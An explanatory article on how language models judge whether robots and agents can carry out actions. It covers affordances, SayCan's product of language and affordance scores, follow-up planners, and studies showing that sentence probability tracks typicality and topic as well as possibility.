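# Plausible Versus Feasible: How Language Models Judge What Robots and Agents Can Do

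## What is the difference between a plausible action and a feasible one?

Engineers use language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, to plan what robots do and, increasingly, to judge how well they do it. The models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from this text, such as which tools suit which jobs and what order steps go in. But an action can sound reasonable in a description even when the robot has no means of carrying it out.

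Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot that they have spilled something and asks for help. The robot has a mobile base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper, and a language model replies, "I can vacuum that up for you." *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this reply to show what a model with no connection to the robot will offer. The reply would hardly seem odd from a person, but it is useless from this robot if there is no vacuum cleaner in the room or the arm cannot work one. It isn't very good advice for people either, because using a vacuum on a liquid is generally a bad idea, as Google's article about the same project, *Making robots more helpful with language*, points out.

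Plausibility is how sensible or likely an action or event sounds when described in words. Feasibility is whether a particular agent (a robot or any other system that acts) can carry out an action from its present state, given its body and skills. Judging feasibility therefore requires knowing which agent will act and when, not just the description of the action. The two often agree because people mostly write about things that people can do, which makes it appealing to use a language model as a judge of feasibility. But a plausible action can be infeasible, and an implausible one can be feasible. For example, "Put the stapler in the frying pan" is an odd request that many robot arms could carry out in seconds.

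### What feasibility depends on

An action can fail because of the objects, the current state of the scene, the agent's body or the skills the agent has learned. The vacuum reply may fail for all four reasons, so cases that fail for only one are more instructive.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) sorts the instructions that a robot should not carry out, including "Put the keyboard inside the cup." Even if the robot can reach both objects, can lift the keyboard and has put hundreds of objects into containers, the keyboard will not fit. A different robot would also fail, because the problem is the objects' properties. Size is the easy one to judge because it is visible. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) also lists weight, which determines how hard a gripper must squeeze, and whether a container is open or sealed, which determines whether it will spill while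 being carried.

The scene changes from minute to minute. Gundawar and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up a block while another block is resting on it. Once the upper block is gone, the same arm can lift the lower one with the same motion. Sometimes the agent's own actions prevent the next step. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a vacuuming action that requires the dust bin not to be full at the start and leaves it full at the end. A robot that has just cleaned one carpet therefore cannot clean a second until it has emptied the bin, though neither the second carpet nor the robot's abilities have changed.

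An agent's embodiment is the body it acts with, including its arms, gripper, reach, strength, sensors and means of moving. The instructions to the model in *AToM-Bot* (2024) describe a robot whose single arm is too short to reach the ground. That robot can't pick up a sock from the floor, even if the sock is light, in plain view and of a kind it regularly picks up from tables. Yeke and colleagues assume a robot with only a camera and a gripper, so it cannot answer "Does the orange smell bad?" Even a suitable arm has to move without exceeding its joint limits, striking itself or hitting an obstacle. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) treats these constraints as a matter of geometry between the robot and its surroundings.

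An action is also infeasible if the robot lacks the skill for it. An arm that is holding a sponge and can easily reach a wet table still cannot wipe it if nobody has trained or programmed it to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the limits of robots that work from a fixed library of skills, because the library does not support tasks that need other skills. The skills that Ahn and colleagues describe are picking up, placing and rearranging objects, opening and closing drawers, and moving between locations, so their robot can help with a spill by fetching a sponge but cannot wipe it up.

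These parts overlap. Whether a bottle is too heavy depends on the arm lifting it, so weight belongs partly to the object and partly to the body. Other researchers divide the subject differently. Gundawar and colleagues group an arm's reach with the stability of a stack, as constraints, while Yeke and colleagues don't count "Turn off the monitor" as infeasible when the monitor is already off, because nothing remains to be done. The four-part division is useful because each part calls for different evidence. A photograph can show much about the objects and the scene, but it can't show what the robot has learned to do, and it shows the robot's reach only poorly.

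One can also measure feasibility by attempting the task. *RoboGene* (2026), a system in which a language model invents practice tasks for robots, includes such a test. Human operators steer the physical robot by remote control through five attempts at each task, and the task's score is the fraction that succeed. The method is direct, but it leaves out one of the four parts, the robot's own skill, because the operator supplies it. A high score means that the robot's body can do the task under human control, but the robot may still fail when running on its own training.

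### Affordance

Robotics uses the term "affordance", borrowed from psychology, for what a situation makes possible for a given body. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, James J. Gibson wrote that the verb "to afford" was in the dictionary but that he had made up the noun, because he wanted a single term that referred to both the environment and the animal. A thing's affordances are what it offers an animal, for good or ill.

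In all of Gibson's examples, what a surface or object affords depends on the body. A flat, level surface affords standing if it is rigid enough for the animal's weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A surface at knee height affords sitting, and knee height differs between a child and an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the fingers have to span opposite faces. A gripper that opens only three inches can't grasp even the five-inch cube.

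Gibson also held that an affordance does not depend on what the observer wants. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter to post. What a scene allows a robot to do is therefore a separate question from what would help. He also held that people can misperceive affordances. Someone may walk into a closed glass door, mistaking it for an open doorway, because the light reaching the eye did not carry enough information about the glass. A model that judges actions from images can make the same kind of mistake.

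Engineers have since narrowed the meaning of "affordance" in different ways. Ahn and colleagues define it as the estimated probability that a skill will succeed from the current state. This probability depends on the robot's skill as well as its body, and the estimate can be wrong. Gundawar and colleagues assign affordances to types of object, ranked by how typical each use is. A chair, for example, is sittable, climbable and a place to put things, in that order. They test models without specifying a robot, so "sittable" may not be a useful description for a robot arm bolted to a table. From here on, affordance means what an object or scene allows a particular agent to do, except in discussions of SayCan, where it means Ahn and colleagues' probability.

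### What the models compute

A language model computes a probability for each token that could come next in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Engineers train the model by feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

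The same numbers give a probability for a whole phrase by multiplication:

p(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × … × p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose, with invented figures, that after a question about a spill the model gives "find" a probability of 0.2, then "a" 0.5, then "sponge" 0.3. The phrase "find a sponge" scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. Nothing in the calculation consults a robot. One can describe the robot in the text that comes before, and the probabilities will shift, but they shift toward what a text about such a robot would be likely to contain. Developers usually go on to train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. That too changes which continuations are likely without attaching any of them to a motor. As Ahn and colleagues put the problem, the models never observe what their output does to the physical world.

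Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, trace the general difficulty to Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990, the problem of connecting words to sensing and movement. They place current solutions on a spectrum. Toward one end, a person writes a fixed set of formal expressions or skills, and the language model translates requests into them. Toward the other, one network maps words and images almost directly to movements. Networks of this second kind that use camera images are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

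A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In a common design, a second network converts the picture into numbers that the language model processes alongside the words. A picture can help the model judge feasibility by showing the present state, for example that the room has no vacuum cleaner or that the drawer is shut. It will not usually show that the dust bin is full or how much the bottle weighs. The model still generates likely text, but the picture now affects which text is likely.

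### Policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial: it acts, receives a number for the result, and adjusts so as to collect more. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The reward is the number it receives. The value function estimates the future reward from a given state. For a policy π, in state s, taking action a, Ahn and colleagues write it in the standard form

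Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

with later rewards discounted, so that they count for less. E means the average over the ways things could turn out, and R is the reward at each step t.

The value function connects to feasibility when the reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The value is then the probability of success, because a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an average of p. If a robot picks up a can seven times in ten from where it now stands, the value there is 0.7. Better training could raise that to 0.9 in the same kitchen with the same arm and can, so the value depends on the policy as well as the scene.

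Ahn and colleagues showed videos of attempts to three human raters and gave a reward of 1 if two of them agreed that the attempt had succeeded. Human raters are slow and cost money, so it is attractive to replace them with a reward model, a model whose score is used to train, select or monitor an agent.

### How to get a judgment out of a model

There are four common ways to do it, and they do not yield the same kind of information.

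The most direct way to get a model's judgment of an action is to measure the probability it gives to a phrase describing that action. The engineer fixes a list of candidate actions, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table", and compares their probabilities. Ahn and colleagues chose this method because a model writing freely can propose actions the robot does not have. However, the comparison always ranks some action highest, even when none would work. The scores also depend on wording, so "grab the sponge" and "pick up the sponge" get different scores even though they describe the same movement.

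A yes/no verdict records whether an action or outcome meets a standard. The automated judge in *RoboGene* receives a task description and the robot's limits, then returns separate scores of 1 or 0 for whether the task is clear, whether it suits the robot's body, and whether it is "semantically plausible" in its setting. Separate scores are useful because a plausible task may still not suit the robot's body. A yes/no verdict alone doesn't distinguish a near miss from an absurdity, but the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" recovers some of that difference if the engineer can see it.

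A numerical rating places something on a scale, such as how complete a task is from 0 to 100. The scale has more possible answers than a verdict, but the model generates "70" the same way it generates any other text. A rating of 70 does not mean a 70 percent chance of anything until someone has checked the ratings against outcomes.

Finally, one can ask a model which of two attempts is better. This comparison needs no scale and is useful for training because it gives a direction of improvement. However, it doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded. If both robots dropped the cup, the model will still pick one unless the question allows "neither".

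### Where the judgment enters

A plausible action can prove infeasible as early as the choice of a goal. *RoboGene* describes a model proposing that a pair of fixed arms write the number 2 on a whiteboard. The proposal sounds reasonable, but the operators steered the arms from the opposite side of the table, so their controls were mirrored and they could not trace the figure. The task scored zero. Instructions from people also need to be checked for feasibility. Yeke and colleagues use "abstention" to mean not carrying out an instruction that is impossible, ambiguous or at odds with the scene. Some reasons to abstain do not concern feasibility. For example, "Hand me my favorite drink" is easy to carry out, but a robot cannot tell which drink is meant without knowing the person.

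Feasibility is most directly at issue when a system scores an action before the agent takes it. *CWM* (2026) studies agents in text-based simulated worlds, where the list of available actions is long and many of them sound plausible but are physically wrong. It trains a scorer to remove bad options before planning starts. The scorer learns to rank the right action above tempting wrong ones, instead of labeling each action valid or invalid in isolation. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) uses a different check for robot movements. The policy proposes several movements. For each one, one network predicts the state that would follow, and another tries to infer the action from that change. The movement ranks lower if the inferred action doesn't match the proposed one.

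Checks of this kind rely on predictions, which can also be merely plausible. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that a model predict different effects when two courses of action would have different effects. If a model generates a convincing video of the cup arriving on the shelf however the arm moves, it doesn't help choose a movement.

The remaining place is when the judge scores a rollout, the recording of one attempt at a task from start to end. Feasibility is no longer in doubt, because the robot either managed the task or did not, but a failed attempt can look like success in the recording. For example, the gripper may close near the cup and the arm may rise while the cup stays on the table. False credit is a high score given to an attempt that did not fulfil the task. If a model overrates an action beforehand, the failure is visible when the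 robot tries it, but overrating a finished attempt puts the failure into the record as a success. If a policy is learning from that record, it is trained to repeat the failure.

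## How did SayCan separate what sounds useful from what the robot can do?

Ahn and colleagues built SayCan to keep a robot from acting on answers like the vacuum reply. "Say" stands for the language model and "Can" for an estimate of what the robot can do. SayCan is old by the standards of the field, but it computes plausibility and feasibility as two separate numbers, so researchers can remove either one and see which tasks fail.

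Google published SayCan in April 2022 with the language model FLAN, and revised it in August with a larger one, PaLM. The feasibility score helped FLAN much more than PaLM, so each result below includes the model used.

### Two scores and a product

The robot has a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a policy that moves the robot, a short label such as "find a sponge", and an affordance, which is its estimated chance of success. The language model estimates how likely each label is as the next step after the user's instruction. Ahn and colleagues combine the two probabilities to estimate how likely a skill is to make progress on the instruction.

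An attempt either succeeds or fails, so for any skill

p(progress) = p(success) × p(progress if it succeeds) + p(failure) × p(progress if it fails)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes everything after the plus sign. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score for its label. With i for the instruction, s for the current state and ℓ for the label, this leaves

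p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The system only has to find the skill with the largest value, so it doesn't need the exact probability.

Both assumptions are rough. A robot that fails to pick up an open can may knock it over and leave the user worse off, but the formula treats that the same as a harmless miss. The probability of a label is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelled label, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the scores. When too many of the examples they gave the model mentioned apples, the scores for apples were wrong.

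A skill's usefulness depends on the current state, but SayCan's language score does not reflect that state. For example, finding a sponge is no progress for a robot that is already holding one. The team therefore added a rule that stops the robot from repeating a skill it has already completed, such as driving to a table it is already next to.

### One decision, step by step

The language model first receives 17 sample exchanges in which someone asks a kitchen robot for something and the robot answers with numbered steps ending in "done". The user's instruction goes at the end. SayCan then runs a loop:

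1. The language model scores the label of every skill on the list as the next numbered step.
2. An affordance function estimates each skill's chance of success from the current state.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the largest product.
5. The program adds that skill's label to the text and starts again, until "done" has the largest product.

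Suppose a user spills a drink and asks for something to clean it up, but no sponge is in view. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "find a coke" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The language score alone would select "pick up the sponge", which sounds like a sensible next step but is impossible with no sponge in reach. The affordance score alone can't favor the sponge over the coke, because the robot can look for either. Multiplying the two scores selects "find a sponge". On their project page, Ahn and colleagues show a real case where the affordances overrode the language model's preference for picking up a sponge. Once the robot is in front of a sponge, the affordance of picking it up rises, and SayCan selects that action.

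The list of skill labels rules out some actions before any multiplication. "Vacuum the floor" is not on the list, so the robot can't choose it, however high a probability the language model would give it. In effect, the list limits the choice to skills the robot has, so the affordance only needs to account for the current state.

### Where the affordance numbers came from

In principle, each SayCan skill has a learned value function. In the system that Ahn and colleagues tested, only the skills for picking up objects had one.

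The team trained the value function for picking by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Ideally its output would have been the probability of success. In practice it stayed around 0.2 when the robot could not pick up the object and reached about 0.5 when it could, so the team rescaled it:

affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

A raw value of 0.35 therefore became an affordance of 0.5. The team chose the limits by inspecting the values, so the affordance is a useful score but not a measured probability of success.

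Policies trained to imitate human operators succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, so SayCan used the imitation policies to move the arm and the reinforcement-learning value function to predict whether they would succeed. This works if both kinds of policy fail in the same situations. They probably do when the object is missing, but this is less certain when the object lies at an awkward angle.

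The other affordances came from simple rules. The score for driving to a place depended on distance. An error in the printed formula makes it always equal 1, but its constants imply a score that falls from 1 at the destination to 0 at 100 meters. Anything within ten meters would get at least 0.9, so the score would rule out almost nothing in a kitchen. Putting an object down always got 1, which left feasibility entirely to the language model, because the team found that the model could tell from the text that a robot must pick something up first.

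SayCan gave "done" a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when it could do nothing else. This low value also makes the robot less likely to stop while it can still act. Suppose the robot has delivered one of two sodas, and the language model gives "done" 0.8 and "find a pepsi" 0.1. If the affordance of finding the pepsi is 0.95, the products are 0.08 and 0.095, so the robot goes on. Ahn and colleagues show a run in which the affordances helped the user by preventing an early stop after the first can, although the constant for "done" doesn't depend on what the robot can do.

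### The kitchen test

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen, with 15 objects and five known locations. The instructions ranged from single skills ("How would you let go of the coke can?") to requests that took many steps. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfil the instruction, and three judged videos of the robot trying to carry it out. A plan or attempt counted as a success if at least two of its three judges approved it.

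With PaLM, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the share of correct plans fell only to 81%, but the share of completed tasks fell to 60%. When a correct plan failed, the chosen skills had scored highest but didn't work when the robot tried them. Drawer tasks were the worst case. A rule treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. All the plans for these tasks were correct, but only 33% of the attempts succeeded, mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

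To measure what the affordances added, the team removed them and let the robot follow the language score alone. They also let the model write its plan freely, then matched each step to the label closest in meaning. Wenlong Huang and three co-authors had proposed a similar method earlier in 2022. The table shows the share of correct plans.

| Method | FLAN | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Language score × affordance | 70% | 84% |
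| Language score alone | 38% | 67% |
| Free writing, matched to the nearest label | 43% | 74% |

Matching the model's freely written steps to the robot's skills lost information. When a user asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the model wrote "find a drink". That phrase left out the workout, and the matching step turned it into "find a coke can". SayCan scored each skill using the whole instruction, and the robot brought water.

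The language model was also necessary. When the team removed it and gave the 101 instructions directly to the robot's policies, none succeeded, because the policies had been trained only on short labels. When the team first matched each instruction to the nearest known label, 9% succeeded, all of them requests for a single skill.

Ahn and colleagues write that grounding "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines". With FLAN, that is fair against the language score alone (70% against 38%) and generous against free writing (70% against 43%). With PaLM it is wrong, because performance rose by about a quarter over the language score alone (from 67% to 84%) and about a seventh over free writing (from 74% to 84%). Google's own summary, *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), says instead that grounding "nearly halves errors". With PaLM, that holds against the language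 score alone, where wrong plans fell from 33% to 16%. Against free writing they fell by about two fifths, from 26% to 16%.

Removing the affordances also removes the 0.1 on "done", so some of the improvement may come from fewer early stops and have little to do with what the robot can do.

### The same words in a different state

The most informative part of the test is a group of 11 instructions that the team called "embodiment". The name is a little misleading, because the team varied where the robot stood and what it was holding, not its body. For example, they told the robot to put the coke can down on the far counter from four starting points: next to the user, at the table, at the table holding the can, and at the far counter holding the can. In the first case the robot has to find the can, pick it up, carry it over and put it down, while in the last it only has to put it down.

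These four cases have identical wording and differ in little besides their starting points. A language model that receives only the words will therefore score the possible next steps identically in all four, but no single plan suits them all.

With FLAN, SayCan planned seven of the 11 instructions correctly (64%). The language score alone got two right (18%), and letting the model write plans freely got none. This comparison isolates the value of a feasibility score better than any other in the test, but with only 11 instructions, each one changes the score by nine percentage points. Most of SayCan's failures here came from affordance functions that wrongly estimated what the robot could do in the situation.

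Making the language model larger didn't help much with the embodiment instructions. Ahn and colleagues repeated the free-writing method with PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Over all 101 instructions, the share of correct plans rose from 38% to 72% to 74%. On the 11 embodiment instructions, it went from 27% to 27% to 36%, a gain of one instruction. Larger models were much better at working out what people wanted, but the text still contained no information about where the can was.

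The affordances couldn't correct every mistake either. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance functions, which is roughly ten and six of the about 16 plans that were wrong with PaLM. The language model's errors were mostly about what the user had asked for. It stopped after bringing one of two objects, or mishandled negation ("bring me something that isn't an apple") and vague descriptions such as a drink with caffeine. An apple on the table is easy to pick up, so its affordance is high whether or not the user wanted an apple.

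### Reporting failures back to the planner

SayCan's loop adds a skill's label to the text whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, the text still contains "2. pick up the sponge", and the likely next step is "bring it to you". The affordance for driving is close to 1 everywhere in the kitchen, so it won't prevent the trip, and the robot can arrive with an empty gripper.

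*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added feedback to the text from which the language model plans its next step. After each skill, the program adds a line with the result ("success" or "failure") and, in some versions, a list of the objects in the scene. In a comparison over 120 runs in the same kind of kitchen, including some where people deliberately made skills fail, SayCan completed 30.8% of the runs and the new system 60.4%. When people interfered, SayCan succeeded in 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and in none of the tasks that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen, while the new system succeeded in 33% to 75%, depending on the type of task. The difference was smaller when nobody interfered. On simple manipulation, for example, the new system succeeded 75% of the time and SayCan 50%.

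Attempting a task can give the planner evidence about feasibility that a camera can't. In one demonstration, the user asked the robot to put any two blocks into a purple bowl, and the experimenters had made the purple block too heavy to lift. The attempt failed, someone told the model that the block was too heavy, and the model proposed to "find a lighter block". Trying first is a worse way to test whether the robot can move a full glass, because a failed attempt could spill it.

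The reports also have to be accurate. In the kitchen test, people supplied the lists of objects, and a trained classifier judged whether each skill had succeeded. If the classifier wrongly reports a failure, the robot repeats a step it has already done, and if it wrongly reports a success, the text is as misleading as SayCan's was. The language model also sometimes proposed skills for objects that were not there, despite the reports, so putting the facts into the prompt does not guarantee that they will outweigh a likely continuation.

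### Scoring one word at a time

SayCan has to score every label on its list at every step, and the list grows quickly. A robot that can put any of 20 objects on any other needs 380 labels for that alone.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, removed the list by applying the product to each token as the model writes the command. With w₁ to w_N for the tokens of the command, the score is

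p(command | s, i) ∝ ∏ₙ p_LM(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, i) × p_G(w₁, …, wₙ | s)

where ∏ means "multiply over all the tokens", p_LM comes from the language model, and p_G is a grounding function that measures how well the command so far fits the state. This function has to work on unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score high if the robot can pick up anything at all, and the score should drop for the wrong objects only when the command names one.

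They derive the formula with Bayes' rule, and one step of the derivation bears directly on plausibility. Before they simplify it, the score for a whole command w is proportional to

[p(w | i) / p(w)] × p(w | s)

Dividing by p(w), the probability of a command regardless of what the user asked for, would lower the scores of commands that are common in text. Huang and colleagues leave p(w) out because they assume it is the same for every command. But a language model gives some commands a higher p(w) because they are much more common in writing, and without the division these commands keep that advantage. SayCan has the same weakness because it also doesn't divide by p(w).

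In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded in 64% of tasks and the simplest version of the new method in 50%, but SayCan used about 114 times as many tokens. A version that kept several unfinished commands under consideration before choosing one succeeded in 60% of tasks and used 4.3 times as many tokens as the simplest version. Huang and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is true of the 60% version but overstated for the simplest one.

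They also used the method in SayCan's kitchen, on requests that named no object, such as "bring me the fruit". The share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58%. On requests that did name the object, both systems planned correctly 85% of the time. The grounding function here was an off-the-shelf object detector with no information about the robot's arm, so the gain came from checking what was in the scene.

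One of their analyses tested whether a command's wording is enough to tell if it is feasible. They listed every meaningful pick-and-place command for a simulated table, grouped the commands by similar wording, and marked which were feasible in four different scenes. Most were infeasible, and the feasible ones were not always close together in this grouping. Two commands can have almost identical wording even though only one is possible, for instance because a block named in the other has another block on top of it.

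With this method, someone still has to build the feasibility score. Huang and colleagues built a different one for each setting. On the simulated table they took it from the network that moved the arm, and in a maze from a value function trained by reinforcement learning. For safety they wrote a rule that penalized any command containing "red" or "knife", because they had designated red boxes and knives as hazards. They leave open whether a single grounding function could work for robots in general.

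### Checking several steps ahead

SayCan estimates whether a skill will work now, but not whether the way the robot carries it out will spoil a later step. In *Text2Motion*, Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) describe an arm that has to put an out-of-reach blue object on a rack. It has to pick up a hook, pull the object closer, then pick the object up and place it. Where the gripper holds the hook determines whether the pull can work.

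Suppose, with invented numbers, that gripping the hook in the middle succeeds with probability 0.95 but leaves only a 0.2 chance of a successful pull, while gripping it near the end succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves a 0.9 chance. A planner that considers only the first step grips the middle, even though gripping near the end is more likely to succeed over both steps (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19).

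*Text2Motion* does this calculation for whole plans. The estimated chance that a plan of H skills will succeed is

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

Each Q is the value function of one skill, and each a is a detail of how the robot performs it, such as where it grips or how far it pulls. The robot observes only the first state, s₁, and trained models predict the later ones. A search then finds the values of a that make the product largest. The language model either writes several complete plans to be checked this way or suggests several next skills, which the planner ranks by multiplying the language score by the feasibility score. The full system combines the two approaches. Because a value function can be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data, the planner also discards plans that lead into such situations.

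Lin and colleagues also changed how a plan ends. In one of their examples, a user asks the robot to move all the dishes to the sink, and there are two. The language model may give a high probability to a plan that moves only one dish, and that plan may also be very likely to work, so the product of the two scores will favor it even though it leaves a dish behind. Their system has the language model translate the instruction into conditions a program can check, such as whether the red object is on the rack, and accepts a plan only if the predicted result meets them.

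On its tabletop tasks, the system succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier planners that used language models. Many of these tasks were chosen because their steps depend on each other, which SayCan's method ignores, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary fetching. The system also needs to know the position of every relevant object, and it goes back to a fixed library of skills, each with its own value function. It looks further ahead than *Grounded Decoding* but accepts a narrower range of commands.

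### Alternatives to the product

More recent systems have replaced the product of two scores in different ways. *CWM* trains one scorer to produce a single number that reflects both how relevant an action is and whether it would work. *PhysReflect-VLA* keeps a separate check on the proposed movements but does not need a label or a value function for each skill. A vision-language-action model is a single network, so it has no separate feasibility score to inspect unless engineers add a check.

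Ichter and Hausman say SayCan is safer because a user can look at the language score and the affordance separately. If the robot goes to pick up a sponge that isn't there, an engineer can check whether the affordance was too high or the language score was high enough to outweigh a low affordance, and so which one to fix. The engineer can't make this check when a single network makes the same mistake.

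## Does the probability a model gives a sentence track whether the event is possible?

For some actions, such as putting an object down, SayCan's language score also had to serve as a feasibility score. This works only if the model gives lower probabilities to descriptions of events that can't happen. Psychologists tested a version of that idea two decades earlier on much simpler programs.

In 2000, Glenberg and Robertson gave people descriptions of unusual situations, some sensible and some not. In one, a person uses a newspaper to protect their face from the wind, and in another, a person tries to do so with a matchbook. Across three experiments, participants found it "trivially easy" to tell the sensible descriptions from the nonsense. Latent Semantic Analysis and Hyperspace Analogue to Language, two programs that represented a word's meaning by its relations to other words in large collections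 of text, could not. Glenberg and Robertson argued that such programs could never handle new situations, because nothing ties their symbols to perception or action. A reader can tell that a newspaper is large and stiff enough to shield a face without having read about anyone using one that way.

In another of their passages, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater to use in its place. Clothes are the obvious filling. Leaves are odd but would work, and water would not. People rated the version with leaves as much more sensible than the one with water. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Jones and colleagues tested newer language models on the full set of passages. BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words, did not consistently give the workable option a higher probability than the impossible one.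 GPT-3, a much larger model, gave the workable option a higher probability on average.

GPT-3's result counts against the claim that a program can't learn this from text at all. But an average can hide many passages that the model ranked the wrong way round, and Jones and colleagues did not report how many. Glenberg and Robertson balanced the passages so that the workable object was no more closely related to the topic than the useless one. That was a sensible precaution in 2000, but it means the passages can't show what happens when the useless object is the one that fits the topic.

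### What else goes into the score

The probability a model gives a sentence is an estimate of how likely that exact wording is to appear in text. It depends partly on whether the event is possible, but also on how typical the event is, how closely the words relate to their context, the choice of wording and the sentence's length.

Suppose a planner uses a language model to compare phrases that could follow "To tidy up, the robot will". In this invented example, the model gives the four words of "throw away the can" probabilities of 0.05, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.003. In "discard the can", the first word is less likely, at 0.001, so the product is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001. The first phrase is 30 times as probable, although both describe the same action.

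If "sink" has a probability of 0.01 where "can" had 0.2, "throw away the sink" comes to 0.00015, which ranks it above "discard the can" even though the sink is bolted to the wall. Longer sentences also score lower, because every extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1. Adding "on the table" (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.2) makes the instruction more precise but moves it to the bottom of the list.

| Phrase | Probability | Average per word |
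|---|---|---|
| "throw away the can" | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| "throw away the sink" | 0.00015 | 0.11 |
| "discard the can" | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| "throw away the can on the table" | 0.000021 | 0.21 |

The last column applies a common correction for length, taking the nth root of the product of a phrase's n word probabilities, which is a kind of average. This removes the penalty on the long phrase but leaves "discard the can" even further behind the sink phrase, because the easily predicted word "away" raises the average of any phrase that contains it.

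Researchers remove much of the effect of other factors by comparing minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible or more plausible sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, built most of their sentence pairs by swapping the two participants in an event. "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences use the same words, so neither word frequency nor length can explain a difference in score. Other swaps made an event unlikely but not impossible, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". The researchers tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), which has 30 billion parameters. The human figures are averages of many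 people's ratings of each sentence.

| Kind of pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 100% | 93–98% |
| "The actor won the award" / "The actor won the battle" | 99% | 86–93% |
| "The cop is arresting the criminal" / "The criminal is arresting the cop" | 100% | 79–89% |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 95% | 74–84% |

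The models did best on pairs where one sentence described an impossible event. People scored 100% on those pairs, but that is less impressive than it looks because the team kept only participants who clearly separated the two kinds of sentence. On the nanny pairs, larger models did better, but even MPT scored well below people.

These results offer little guidance on how a planner should use the scores, because a planner rarely compares sentences made of the same words. Kauf and colleagues also compared scores across pairs. People's ratings of a sentence and its swapped version tended to move in opposite directions or showed no clear pattern. The models' scores for the two versions rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the words in a sentence affected the scores more than who did what to whom.

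Rewording had a similar effect. People gave "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" nearly the same rating, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 across all such pairs. The models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. Changing a sentence from active to passive mattered much less, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description can't be used directly to measure its plausibility. SayCan uses it this way when it compares labels with different verbs and nouns, though a fixed style of label probably reduces the problem.

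### When the impossible word fits the topic

In nearly all of these pairs, the possible event was also the typical one. Michaelov and colleagues separated possibility from typicality, and also varied how related the last word was to the topic. Their English sentences share a beginning, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and differ in the last word. "Doctor" is possible and typical. "Patient" and "guest" are possible but unusual, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything. "Patient" and "medication" are related to the topic, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

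They used about 150 English pairs for each comparison and list scores for 40 models. The table shows the scores for one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The words stand for the type of sentence in the whole set.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% |
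| guest | stamp | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% |

All 40 models scored below chance on the comparison in the bottom row, between 17% and 43%, because relatedness favored the impossible sentence and nothing favored the possible one. On a smaller set of Mandarin sentences, scores ranged from 22% to 50%.

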